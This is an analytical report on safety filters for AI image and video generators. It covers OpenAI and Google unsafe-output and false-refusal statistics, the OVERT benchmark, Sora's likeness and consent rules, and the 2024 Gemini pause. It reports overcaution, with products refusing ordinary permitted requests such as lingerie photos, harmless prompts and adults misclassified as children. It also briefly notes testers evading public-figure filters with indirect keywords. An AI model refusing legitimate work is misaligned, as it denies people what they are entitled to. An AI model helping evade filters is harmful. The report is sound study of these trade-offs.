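| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
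| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

"Other" covers a mixture that includes religious figures, invented compromising scenes with real people, and attempts to trick the safety stack.

Sunburst's filters blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and only about one in ten produced an allowed picture, compared with 87.7% of the hateful prompts. One possible reason is that nudity is visible in the picture, so a generator that follows a sexual prompt faithfully will usually break the rule. Hatred depends more on context and wording, and a picture can leave out the insult while keeping the people and the setting. The two sets of prompts may also have differed in how blunt they were.

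OpenAI seems to rely mainly on filters to enforce its sexual content rules, whereas Black Forest Labs tried to remove the ability to make sexual images from FLUX.2's weights. Few sexual prompts led to an allowed picture, so OpenAI's generator may offer little protection if someone gets past the filters. However, the results for 2.5 don't show which check stopped a request, and the generator might have drawn something harmless from some of the prompts that the first check refused.

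The filters look weakest on wrongdoing. About 13% of Sunburst's results for wrongdoing prompts were either blocked or unsafe. If all of them were real violations, the filters missed 22% of them, compared with 0.6% for sexual content. OpenAI doesn't define the category in detail, but it may include pictures whose harm depends on their use, such as forged receipts, which can look exactly like real ones.

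### Why the differences are not significant

Sunburst's overall unsafe output rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference overall or in any category, mainly because failures are rare. OpenAI publishes percentages without counts, but the percentages for sexual prompts fit a test of 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0, two for Flare and one for Sunburst.

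OpenAI used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts on which two models had different results and checks whether they favour one model more than chance would explain. In the best case for Sunburst, Images 2.0 failed the one prompt that Sunburst failed and three more that Sunburst passed. If chance alone decided which model passed each of those three, all three would favour the same model 25% of the time, far above the usual 5% limit. OpenAI would need many more sexual prompts to find out whether Sunburst handles them more safely.

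Some other changes were statistically significant. The share of prompts that ended in an allowed picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share of blocks fell. Twelve of OpenAI's 60 comparisons passed the 5% threshold, but about three would be expected to pass by chance because OpenAI didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. The newer models probably turn more hostile prompts into allowed pictures, but the evidence that customers see fewer unsafe pictures is weak.

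### What an unsafe output rate of 1% means

Images 2.0 has an unsafe output rate of 0.87% (in instant mode) in its own system card and 1.64% in the Images 2.5 card. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the second test apparently used different prompts, and OpenAI may also have changed the grader, the policy or the filters in the five months between the cards. On the same prompts in the second card, Sunburst's rate is 1.09%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, which suggests that safety improved. Comparing Sunburst's rate with the 0.87% from the first card would suggest the opposite.

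The figures also depend on the grader. Ten judgements reduce random mistakes, but they can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. In the instant-mode test, the grader labelled 2,427 pictures harmless. If 1% of those were violations that the filters also let through, the number of unsafe outputs would rise from 27 to 51. Such shared mistakes are plausible because the grader and the filters apply the same company's policy and may interpret it the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

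That policy is also the standard for the test. When OpenAI decided in 2025 to allow pictures of adult public figures, some pictures that had violated the policy no longer did. A company can therefore lower its unsafe output rate by loosening its rules. Someone who thinks the rules are too loose or too strict would need to see the pictures or have them graded against another policy.

A fixed set of prompts also can't represent an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. Real attempts aren't independent, because repeating a prompt that the filters reliably catch won't help much, while an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Repeated attempts are one reason to look for patterns across a customer's requests. For biological misuse, OpenAI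 combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that keep offending.

OpenAI doesn't publish how often ordinary use leads to an unsafe picture, which is the most important missing figure. Suppose that, out of a billion pictures, one in 10,000 came from a prompt like those in the test, and 1% of those were unsafe and reached the customer. That would be 1,000 unsafe pictures, or 10 if such prompts were a hundred times rarer. The test also can't measure the unprompted nudity that OpenAI saw in DALL·E 3, because it uses only prompts intended to cause violations.

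### When better pictures require a new rule

Improvements that customers want can also make new kinds of forbidden content possible. Images 2.0 renders dense text and detail much better than its predecessors, so it can draw a convincing infographic. OpenAI asked it for infographics that could help a beginner make dangerous substances such as biological toxins, and had a bioweapons expert check the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found them accurate enough to potentially help.

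OpenAI responded by adapting its biological safety policy to images and using the safety reasoning model to enforce it on every input and output. It tested this filter on 772 relevant images. The company reports that recall (the share of violating images that the filter catches) and precision (the share of caught images that violate the policy) were both comparable to those of its text filters, but gives neither figure.

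For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests designed for language models. The generator had to draw its working and final answer in a picture, and the company graded the answer. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological capability, but the company kept the filter as a precaution. This image policy is unusual because the harm depends on the words and diagrams being correct. A blurred or garbled picture would be safe, so training for legible text removes an accidental protection.

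### Video: more frames to check

A video filter has far more to check than an image filter. Google's newest video model, introduced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), makes clips of up to 15 seconds, which at 24 frames per second contain up to 360 frames. Checking only one frame per second would reduce that to 15, but the filter would then miss about half of the forbidden images that appear for half a second.

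Checking every frame increases the chance of flagging a harmless clip. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 30% of harmless 360-frame clips. The true share would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so the filter tends to classify them the same way. Still, a threshold that works for single pictures may be too strict for a clip.

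The meaning of a video can also depend on motion. One frame might show a raised hand and the next a person on the floor, but neither frame alone shows an assault. A video filter therefore works better with some description of what happens over time.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the filters around Sora 2, which made video with sound. OpenAI ran the prompt, frames from the finished clip, written descriptions of the scenes and transcripts of the audio through its safety models. One set of classifiers looked for child sexual abuse material, and a reasoning model checked the clip against the wider policy. The card does not give the number of frames examined.

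OpenAI also used stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18, and even stricter ones for clips based on an upload that seemed to show a child. Sora was a social app as well as a generator, so a clip acceptable for the person who made it could still be too mature for the public feed.

To test its filters, OpenAI collected thousands of hostile prompts from outside testers and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The results therefore measure the filters on the finished clip without any effect from refusal training.

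| Type of content | Unsafe clips blocked |
|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% |
| Nudity or sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% |
| Nudity or sexual content without a likeness | 96.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% |

The filters missed about one in 20 unsafe clips for violence and one in 330 for self-harm. The self-harm filter also blocked the largest share of harmless clips, which suggests that OpenAI made it stricter. For sexual content, the filters missed 1.6% of unsafe clips that used a real person's likeness, compared with 4.0% of those that didn't. It makes sense to prioritize clips that use a likeness, because they harm someone who never agreed to appear in them.

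These percentages show the share of unsafe clips that the filters stopped. The unsafe output rate also depends on how many unsafe clips the generator made. If 22% of hostile prompts led to an unsafe clip, as with Images 2.0 in instant mode, a filter that blocked 95% of them would give an unsafe output rate of 1.1%. If every hostile prompt led to one, which is closer to what a helpful-only model might do, the rate would be 5%.

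OpenAI says in *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) that it made its policies for Sora stricter than those for images because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound. It shut down Sora's app and website on 26 April, and TechInformed reported that developers' access would end on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power.

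### Sound

OpenAI's main check on speech in Sora was to transcribe it and scan the text for violations, so the company could use the text filters it already had. This catches a spoken threat or a racist joke, but a transcript does not record whose voice is speaking or a sexual sound that contains no words.

Sound and picture can also be harmless separately but harmful together. "I took the money" is an ordinary line of dialogue, and a mayor at a desk is an ordinary picture, but a clip of a real mayor speaking that line could be a damaging fake. To detect it, a filter has to process the picture, the words and the voice together.

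Music needs a different check because the concern is often imitation. OpenAI blocked attempts to generate music that copied living artists or existing works, and accepted removal requests from creators who thought a clip infringed their work. The company acknowledged that "perfect protections are difficult" for sound.

Google also filters sound, though it explains less. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives*, quotes the error message for an animated historical documentary scene, set in the 1940s, that failed three times in a row. The message attributes the failure to the audio and lists "safety filters or other processing issues" as possible causes. It doesn't identify the sound or confirm that a safety filter was involved, so the developer could only guess at a better prompt.

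### Google's video filters

Google's documentation lists the subjects its filters cover but not how often the filters work. For the Veo video model, Google Cloud checks prompts, uploaded pictures and videos, and finished clips. The documentation has separate error codes for categories such as hate, violence, sexual content, dangerous content and third-party material, but none for sound. If a customer asks for four clips and gets three, a filter has blocked the fourth.

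Google also checks finished clips for memorisation, according to a reply to matstops in another thread on the company's forum, *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*. Memorisation presumably means that the model has copied something from its training data too closely. Such a clip could pass every filter for nudity and violence and still violate someone's copyright or privacy.

Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports that testers found policy violations and that the company fixed specific problems before launch, but it does not say how many there were or how many remained. It also notes that Veo 3 could make deepfakes, though of lower quality than those made with dedicated tools. That was somewhat reassuring in May 2025, but it becomes less so as Google trains each new model to be more realistic. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* reports no decline in safety compared with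 Veo 3.1, but gives no figures. Google does not publish Veo 3.1's violation rate either, so readers can't tell how safe the newer model is.

In May 2026, Google introduced Gemini Omni Flash, which accepts text, pictures, sound and video and lets customers edit a clip through conversation. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) describes its successor, which is meant to offer more natural speech and better consistency. Conversational editing makes filtering harder because a customer can build a forbidden clip through small edits that each look harmless, such as changing the room, then the clothes, then the face. A filter that reads only the latest instruction could miss the result, so filters also have to check the whole clip after each edit.

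Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" but doesn't describe how they work or give an unsafe output rate. It does say that Google restricted one feature at launch, the model's ability to change what people say in an existing video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* explains that the company was still testing how to offer speech changes responsibly. Restricting the feature means Google doesn't have to detect each misuse of it, but it also prevents a business from correcting a misspoken price in its own advertisement.

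## How many legitimate requests do the safeguards block?

In OpenAI's tests of 4o image generation, the safeguards blocked between 0.4% and 17% of the requests that its policy allowed. The range is wide because the company used three kinds of prompts and ran each with and without refusals by the chat model. These results from March 2025 are still the clearest published measurement of how much extra safety increases false refusals.

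### Three sets of prompts

OpenAI left its filters for prompts and finished pictures on throughout, and measured the effect of also letting the chat model decline requests. It reports two scores, "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse". The table shows each score as an error rate, so a "not_overrefuse" score of 0.941 becomes a false refusal rate of 5.9%.

| Prompts | Unsafe output rate, filters only | Unsafe output rate, with chat refusals | False refusal rate, filters only | False refusal rate, with chat refusals |
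|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The outside testers, who came from OpenAI's network and the data company Scale AI, tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable test. OpenAI generated the synthetic conversations from its policies so that the test would cover every part of those policies. The realistic set contains text prompts that OpenAI chose to resemble what customers send.

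On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals prevented 16 unsafe outputs per 1,000 and added 85 false refusals per 1,000, or about five for each unsafe output prevented. On the synthetic prompts, the ratio was more than eleven to one. These ratios are rough because OpenAI doesn't say whether it calculated the false refusal rate from all the prompts or only from the allowed ones.

Refusing five legitimate requests to block one unsafe output might be justified if the unsafe output is a sexual deepfake and the refused requests are for cartoons that the customer can ask for again in different words. It seems less justified if the unsafe output is a film poster with slightly too much blood.

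### Why the cost nearly disappears with realistic prompts

With realistic prompts, chat refusals raised the false refusal rate by only 0.3 percentage points, probably because most of these prompts, such as a request for a birthday card, don't come close to breaking a rule. Testers looking for weaknesses send requests near the limits of the policy, where a chat model easily mistakes an allowed request for a forbidden one.

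If the chat model wrongly declines 8.5% of borderline requests and no others, a set in which one request in 28 is borderline would produce the 0.3-point rise.

The benefit nearly disappeared too, with chat refusals lowering the unsafe output rate by 0.3 points. The rate was still higher than with either set of hostile prompts. OpenAI does not explain this. Plainly worded requests may give the filters fewer warning signs than obvious attempts to trick them, or OpenAI may have drawn the realistic prompts from subjects that its filters handle badly. The low false refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the filters distinguish legitimate requests from unsafe ones, since filters that block very little will also block few legitimate requests.

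Even a rate below 1% affects many people. OpenAI's products now make 4 billion images a week, and a 0.7% block rate at that volume would be 28 million a week. The true number is probably lower, because the realistic prompts were all about subjects covered by safety rules, unlike most requests, and because newer models have replaced 4o image generation.

### Violence costs more than sex

OpenAI also split the results by subject. In the next table, the arrows show the change after adding chat refusals.

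| Subject | Source and number of prompts | Unsafe output rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, abuse and hate | Outside testers, 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Violence, abuse and hate | Synthetic, 1,627 | 4.1% → 3.2% | 11.1% → 17.9% |
| Erotic content | Outside testers, 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Erotic content | Synthetic, 927 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
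| Instructions for illicit activities | Synthetic, 309 | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |

The testers' prompts about violence, abuse and hate showed both the largest safety gain and the largest rise in mistaken refusals. Chat refusals nearly halved the unsafe output rate, but the system then blocked one allowed request in five. OpenAI's policy on this subject has many exceptions, including violence in fiction and hateful symbols in a critical or educational setting. The company says it is hard to separate graphic violence from creative or documentary uses, or bullying from jokes that people make about themselves. The exceptions are meant to protect people such as a historian who needs a propaganda poster for a lesson, but the system is also most likely to refuse these people by mistake.

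Erotic content has fewer exceptions, and the filters already stopped most violations. The drop from 2.9% to 2.1% is about three pictures out of 364.

All these figures depend on OpenAI's policy. The company had decided, for instance, to refuse pictures in the style of a living artist. A student may consider such a request legitimate, but refusing it follows the policy and so does not count as a false refusal. A company can therefore lower its false refusal rate by forbidding more kinds of requests.

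### The adults whom a classifier takes for children

OpenAI knowingly accepted one large source of false refusals by tuning its upload classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases. The classifier labeled every upload as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult, or no photorealistic person.

The test set had nearly 4,000 pictures, including 1,113 of photorealistic children and 919 of photorealistic adults. The classifier had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80 for children. It missed 33 of the pictures of children, but it must have labeled about 1,350 pictures "child", around 270 of them wrongly.

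Recall for adults was only 0.776, so about 206 adults did not get the "adult" label. The classifier recognised photorealistic people of any age with a recall of 0.99, so nearly all of those 206 must have been labelled "child". They make up about one in five adults and most of the 270 mistakes. The rest were pictures such as drawings.

Most of these errors affect adults who look young. The system may block all edits to a portrait of someone in their twenties, even a change of background, and rewording the request won't help because the person's youthful face triggers the block. OpenAI does not break down the errors by gender or ethnicity, so it is unclear whether some groups of adults have this problem more often.

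Outside the test, the classifier could flag more adults than children. More than half of the photorealistic people in the test were children. If only one in ten uploaded photographs of people showed a child, the classifier would correctly flag 97 children and wrongly flag about 180 adults in 1,000 photographs, so nearly two thirds of the people it flagged would be adults.

The cautious threshold is still defensible, because mistaking a child for an adult could allow an abusive edit of the child's image, which is worse than a mislabelled adult having to use other software. OpenAI said it would work on a more accurate classifier.

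### Sora 2

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on clips made from hostile prompts and counted the harmless clips that the filters blocked. The table shows this error next to the share of unsafe clips that the filters missed.

| Type of content | Unsafe clips missed | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content without a likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Nudity or sexual content with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
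| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The self-harm and political persuasion filters seem to strike different balances between missing violations and blocking harmless clips. The self-harm filter missed almost nothing but blocked one in 19 harmless clips, while the political persuasion filter missed more but blocked only one in 75. A company might reasonably want this, since a clip that encourages suicide can do irreversible harm, and mistakenly blocking political speech is also a serious harm.

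Different thresholds can't explain every gap, though. For sexual content, the filters made fewer errors of both kinds when a clip used someone's likeness. They also did better in both columns on extremism and hate than on violence and gore. Either some of the classifiers are better than others, or some kinds of clips are easier to judge.

These false refusal rates are probably higher than the rate for ordinary clips, because harmless clips made from hostile prompts are more likely to resemble violations. The rate for Sora as a whole is probably higher than the table shows, because the table covers only checks on finished clips and leaves out harmless requests that Sora stopped before making a video.

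### What the newer cards leave out

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 do not give a false refusal rate. The instant-mode test for Images 2.0 included 2,427 harmless pictures, so OpenAI could have counted how many of them the checks would have blocked, but it did not publish that number.

In its results for Images 2.5, OpenAI marks blocks as "higher is better". All the prompts were attempts to cause a violation, but the generator could have produced harmless pictures for some of them, and OpenAI counts blocking those pictures as a success too. Readers therefore can't tell whether the small fall in blocks since Images 2.0 means fewer mistaken refusals.

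Without these figures, the low unsafe output rates are hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have made the filters more accurate or made them stricter.

### A benchmark of harmless prompts

Outside researchers can measure false refusals by sending harmless prompts and counting how many are refused. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft. The researchers used a language model to adapt questions from an existing safety dataset and write new ones, then removed prompts that the model classified as harmful. From the rest, they kept those that another AI model, Chameleon, tended to refuse.

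The team tested a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful counterparts. It counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the product refused it or returned a harmless picture.

| Product | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
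| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a simple filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Safer products generally refused more harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and false refusals. But the correlation is imperfect, so better filters could reduce false refusals without making a product less safe. Through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 was safer than Imagen 3 and also made fewer false refusals. In ChatGPT, DALL·E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as it did through the developer interface. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applied stricter rules to the general public. If so, most of ChatGPT's false refusals came from the safeguards around the generator rather than the generator itself.

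The products differed in which harmless prompts they refused. FLUX1.1 Pro, set to its lowest tolerance for unsafe content, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about public information on organisations. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 91% of the prompts about organisations. Imagen 3 refused harmless prompts about sexual content most often, at 68%.

In one category, illegal activities, refusals seemed to depend more on a prompt's wording than on its danger. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro also refused harmless prompts more often. Cheng and colleagues cite a refused prompt for a video game about planning heroin smuggling routes and an accepted one for a realistic scene of smugglers planning their routes in a warehouse.

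Newer models still make similar errors. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw an "escape from the mental hospital map". This is a single case, but it shows the same sensitivity to words that sound alarming out of context.

OVERT can't show how often ordinary customers are refused, because the researchers selected prompts that were likely to be refused. The products it tested are also old by now. Some of the refusals may have been correct under a company's own rules, since the benchmark treats educational use of copyrighted material as harmless and a company may not. When the products did answer the supposedly harmless copyright prompts, they often produced something the graders considered harmful, as Imagen 3 did for 21% of the prompts.

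Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting prompts to avoid false refusals. For harmless prompts about illegal activities, this cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many customers would have received a picture of something they didn't ask for. Safe transformation can have the same problem, and a test that counts only refusals would miss it, because a needlessly tame picture would count as a request served.

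### Complaints from lingerie sellers

Sellers of revealing clothes are among the users most exposed to false refusals, because their ordinary products resemble what the filters are meant to block. The evidence consists of individual reports on Google's developer forum. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a lingerie and sleepwear seller describes using Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) to replace photo shoots with models. After some months of good results, the system began to reject the product pictures. The seller then tried prompts without uploads, and reports that even "nightgown" led to a block.

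A developer replied with a similar problem. Their app lets shoppers see clothes on a picture of themselves, and it worked for office wear and hiking gear but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear. Telling the model to avoid any hint of sexualisation did not help.

In a follow-up post, *Nano Banana Pro*, the seller asks Google to restore its settings from before 20 January 2026 and argues that a blanket restriction penalizes ordinary users for rare abuse. Other users also complained, including a swimwear designer who says the filters flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another had switched to Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 because it accepts swimwear and lingerie.

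People with no problem rarely post on such threads, so the complaints can't show how common the blocks were. They also don't prove that Google changed a filter in January, although several people noticed a change at around the same time. They do show how much a false refusal can affect a user, which a percentage doesn't measure. The blocks covered these users' whole product line, and their alternative was to go back to hiring models, photographers and studios.

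### Google's pause in 2024

Google's attempt to correct a bias led to a much more public failure two years earlier. Image generators tend to draw a narrow range of people when the prompt doesn't specify whom to show. In OpenAI's tests with prompts such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", DALL·E 3 drew a White person 90% of the time. Google tuned Gemini, its chat assistant, to show more variety.

Gemini began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that within three weeks, historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini had gone viral. They showed people of various ethnicities where White people would have been historically accurate. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February. A Google executive apologised the next day in Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

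Google described two faults in Gemini in a statement quoted by The Decoder (2024). The model's tuning to show a range of people did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some "very anodyne prompts" that it misclassified as sensitive. Cheng and colleagues cite a report that Gemini rejected requests for pictures of White people while accepting similar requests for other groups.

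The pause was probably the quickest way to stop the offensive pictures, but it blocked every request for a picture of a person, including harmless ones. Before the pause, the generator had refused only some of those harmless requests.

An image generator can become more varied and more accurate at the same time. OpenAI later tested 4o image generation with prompts that have a predictable answer, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, up from 92% with DALL·E 3. For prompts about unspecified individuals, the share of White people fell from 90% to 67%. This test did not count refusals.

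More recent evidence suggests that Google's generators are still cautious about some of the same subjects. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which stereotypes image generators fall back on. They wrote 1,831 prompts that evoke a known stereotype without naming the trait, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", and requested three pictures for each. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion or profession. The figure for GPT Image 2 was 0.3%.

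The prompts came from lists of stereotypes, so Nano Banana 2 presumably fails much less often in everyday use. But both products received the same prompts, and a gap of about 1,150 pictures out of 5,493 is too large to be chance. Dai and colleagues did not test harmful prompts, so their results can't show whether Google's extra caution prevented any harm.

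## How do companies decide whose likeness may be used?

A company can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to appear. A preference reward usually gives a higher score to a close likeness, but whether the picture is acceptable depends on the consent of the person shown, who isn't part of the conversation.

Two customers can send the same photo with the same request when only one of them has permission, so collecting more preference votes wouldn't show the company which request to allow. Suppose 100 customers upload a photo of a colleague and ask for a birthday video, and 70 of the colleagues have agreed. If the company decides from the photo and request alone, it can allow all 100 and put 30 people in videos they didn't agree to, or refuse all 100 and turn away 70 customers who have permission. It also needs to know who is in the photo and what that person has agreed to. Someone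 might let friends use their face but not strangers, or withdraw permission a week later, and the photo would look the same.

OpenAI has used four different rules since 2023.

| Rule | Product | What software checks | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on public figures | DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Names in prompts, faces in finished pictures | Very little |
| Permission unless the person opts out | 4o image generation, March 2025 | Whether the picture breaks another rule | That people who object know about the opt-out |
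| Consent through a verified character | Sora 2, September 2025 | The person's own recording, and who has access to it | That people with access use it fairly |
| The user's attestation for uploaded photos | Sora, March 2026 | The content of the clip | That the user really has consent |

### Blocking every public figure

To limit images of public figures in DALL·E 3, OpenAI used refusals by ChatGPT, a list of blocked names, a classifier that detected public figures in generated images, and prompt rewriting. For example, ChatGPT rewrote "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" as "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii".

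OpenAI strengthened these checks after a trial of an early version. In more than 100,000 requests, it found about 3,500 pictures of public figures. Some came from prompts that named nobody, since a phrase such as "a famous pop-star" could be enough to produce one. A list of names can't catch these, so the company also had to check the faces in the finished pictures.

OpenAI then tested the launch version on 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce a public figure:

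| Result | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image system refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Picture of a public figure | 0.7% |

Only three or four pictures of public figures got through, but nearly 63% of the prompts produced no picture. Many of these prompts did not explicitly ask for a public figure, so some customers who were refused may not have wanted a picture of one. The launch version produced no pictures of public figures from a second set of 500 prompts, which a language model wrote to request them.

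This rule requires almost no trust in the customer. It also makes no exception for consent, so an actor who would be happy to appear gets the same treatment as one who would object. Its main weakness is that the system may not recognize who is being requested. Testers of DALL·E 3 could sometimes generate images of public figures by using keywords that suggested the person without naming them.

DALL·E 3 posed less risk to private individuals because it worked from text, and a generator can't draw an unknown person from a name. The risk grew when generators began to accept uploaded photos.

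### Letting people opt out

With 4o image generation, OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. It still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. For adult public figures, it applied the same content rules as for uploaded photos of people, including the rules on violence and erotic content.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, explained the decision at the time in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang wrote that the company did not want to decide who is "important enough" to deserve protection, so it created a list for "anyone who can be depicted by our models".

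To honour the opt-out list, the software has to recognise the people on it, presumably with name lists and classifiers like those for DALL·E 3, though OpenAI does not describe this check. The company treats everyone else as having given permission, which is reasonable only if people know that they can object. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison (2025) wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. Two weeks later, an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know about the option.

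The default matters because most people never change it. Suppose 1,000 public figures object to AI pictures of themselves, another 1,000 don't mind, and one in ten in each group contacts the company. An opt-out rule would still let users generate pictures of 900 people who object, while an opt-in rule would block pictures of 900 people who don't mind.

An opt-out helps private people even less. A reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, but it is hard to see how one could work. Private people have no reason to expect that a stranger will upload their photo, and the company could recognise them only if it kept a record of their faces.

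### Recording a character in Sora 2

OpenAI changed the default to opt-in when it released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves speaking and from several angles, and the app turned the recording into a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a character. According to OpenAI, Sora blocked videos of all other real people and did not support making videos of public figures from text. The company also restricted uploads of realistic photos of people and did not allow video uploads.

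The person in the recording decided who could use the character and could withdraw access at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that included the character, even another user's unpublished draft. By March 2026, OpenAI also offered a stricter setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance.

This is the only rule of the four under which the company got the depicted person's permission. The recording also gave the software a face and voice to match. The recording was not complete proof, however, and OpenAI's system card does not explain how the app could tell a live person from a video of someone else playing on a screen.

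Trust still mattered after a person had shared a character, because agreeing to appear in videos does not mean agreeing to every scene. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul allowed people to use his likeness, and users showed him in a fake hit-and-run and causing a scene on an aeroplane. He reportedly shared one such video himself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). Another person with the same settings might have been horrified, and could have deleted the video from Sora but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

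Creative Artists Agency, which represents Scarlett Johansson and Brad Pitt, and United Talent Agency both opted their clients out of Sora in early October. United Talent Agency called the app "exploitation, not innovation". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then announced that Sora would let rights holders opt in, rather than allow portrayals by default. A timeline in Caixin Global's *Hollywood Isn't a Fan of ByteDance's New AI Video Tool* (2026) records a compromise with the industry that month on an opt-in system for artists.

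### Martin Luther King and other dead public figures

The character system did not cover dead people, because they cannot record themselves. Within three weeks of the launch, realistic videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that people also made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X.

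These videos seem to contradict OpenAI's statement that Sora did not make videos of public figures from text. Either the filters failed or OpenAI did not apply the rule to the dead. The second is more likely, because the company later defended such videos in principle, citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures.

Families objected. King's daughter Bernice wrote "Please stop" on X, and Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate said in a joint statement that the company had paused depictions of King and was strengthening its safeguards for historical figures. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* notes that OpenAI acted only after the estate asked. Sora had by then been available for 16 days. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a post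 on a University of North Carolina law journal's site, says the app passed a million downloads in less than five days.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request*, representatives of other historical figures could also ask OpenAI to exclude them. OpenAI therefore required permission from living people before they appeared, but allowed depictions of the dead until someone complained. Historical figures had no protection if their families had died out or did not know about the opt-out.

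OpenAI also had to decide how long a family's control should last. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it was not immediately clear how the company would separate public figures from historical ones. US rules vary by state. In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, and Bernice King said that some states allow up to 100. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so a 70-year term would end in 2038 and a 100-year term in 2068.

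### Taking the user's word for uploaded photos

By March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed its limits on uploads. Sora users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that they had consent from the people pictured and the rights to the photos.

The attestation doesn't verify that the customer has permission. If the 30 customers without permission in the earlier example all tick the box, they get their videos. If the box deters half of them, 15 people still appear in videos without having agreed. The person in the photo may never find out, whereas a character's owner could see every video that used the character.

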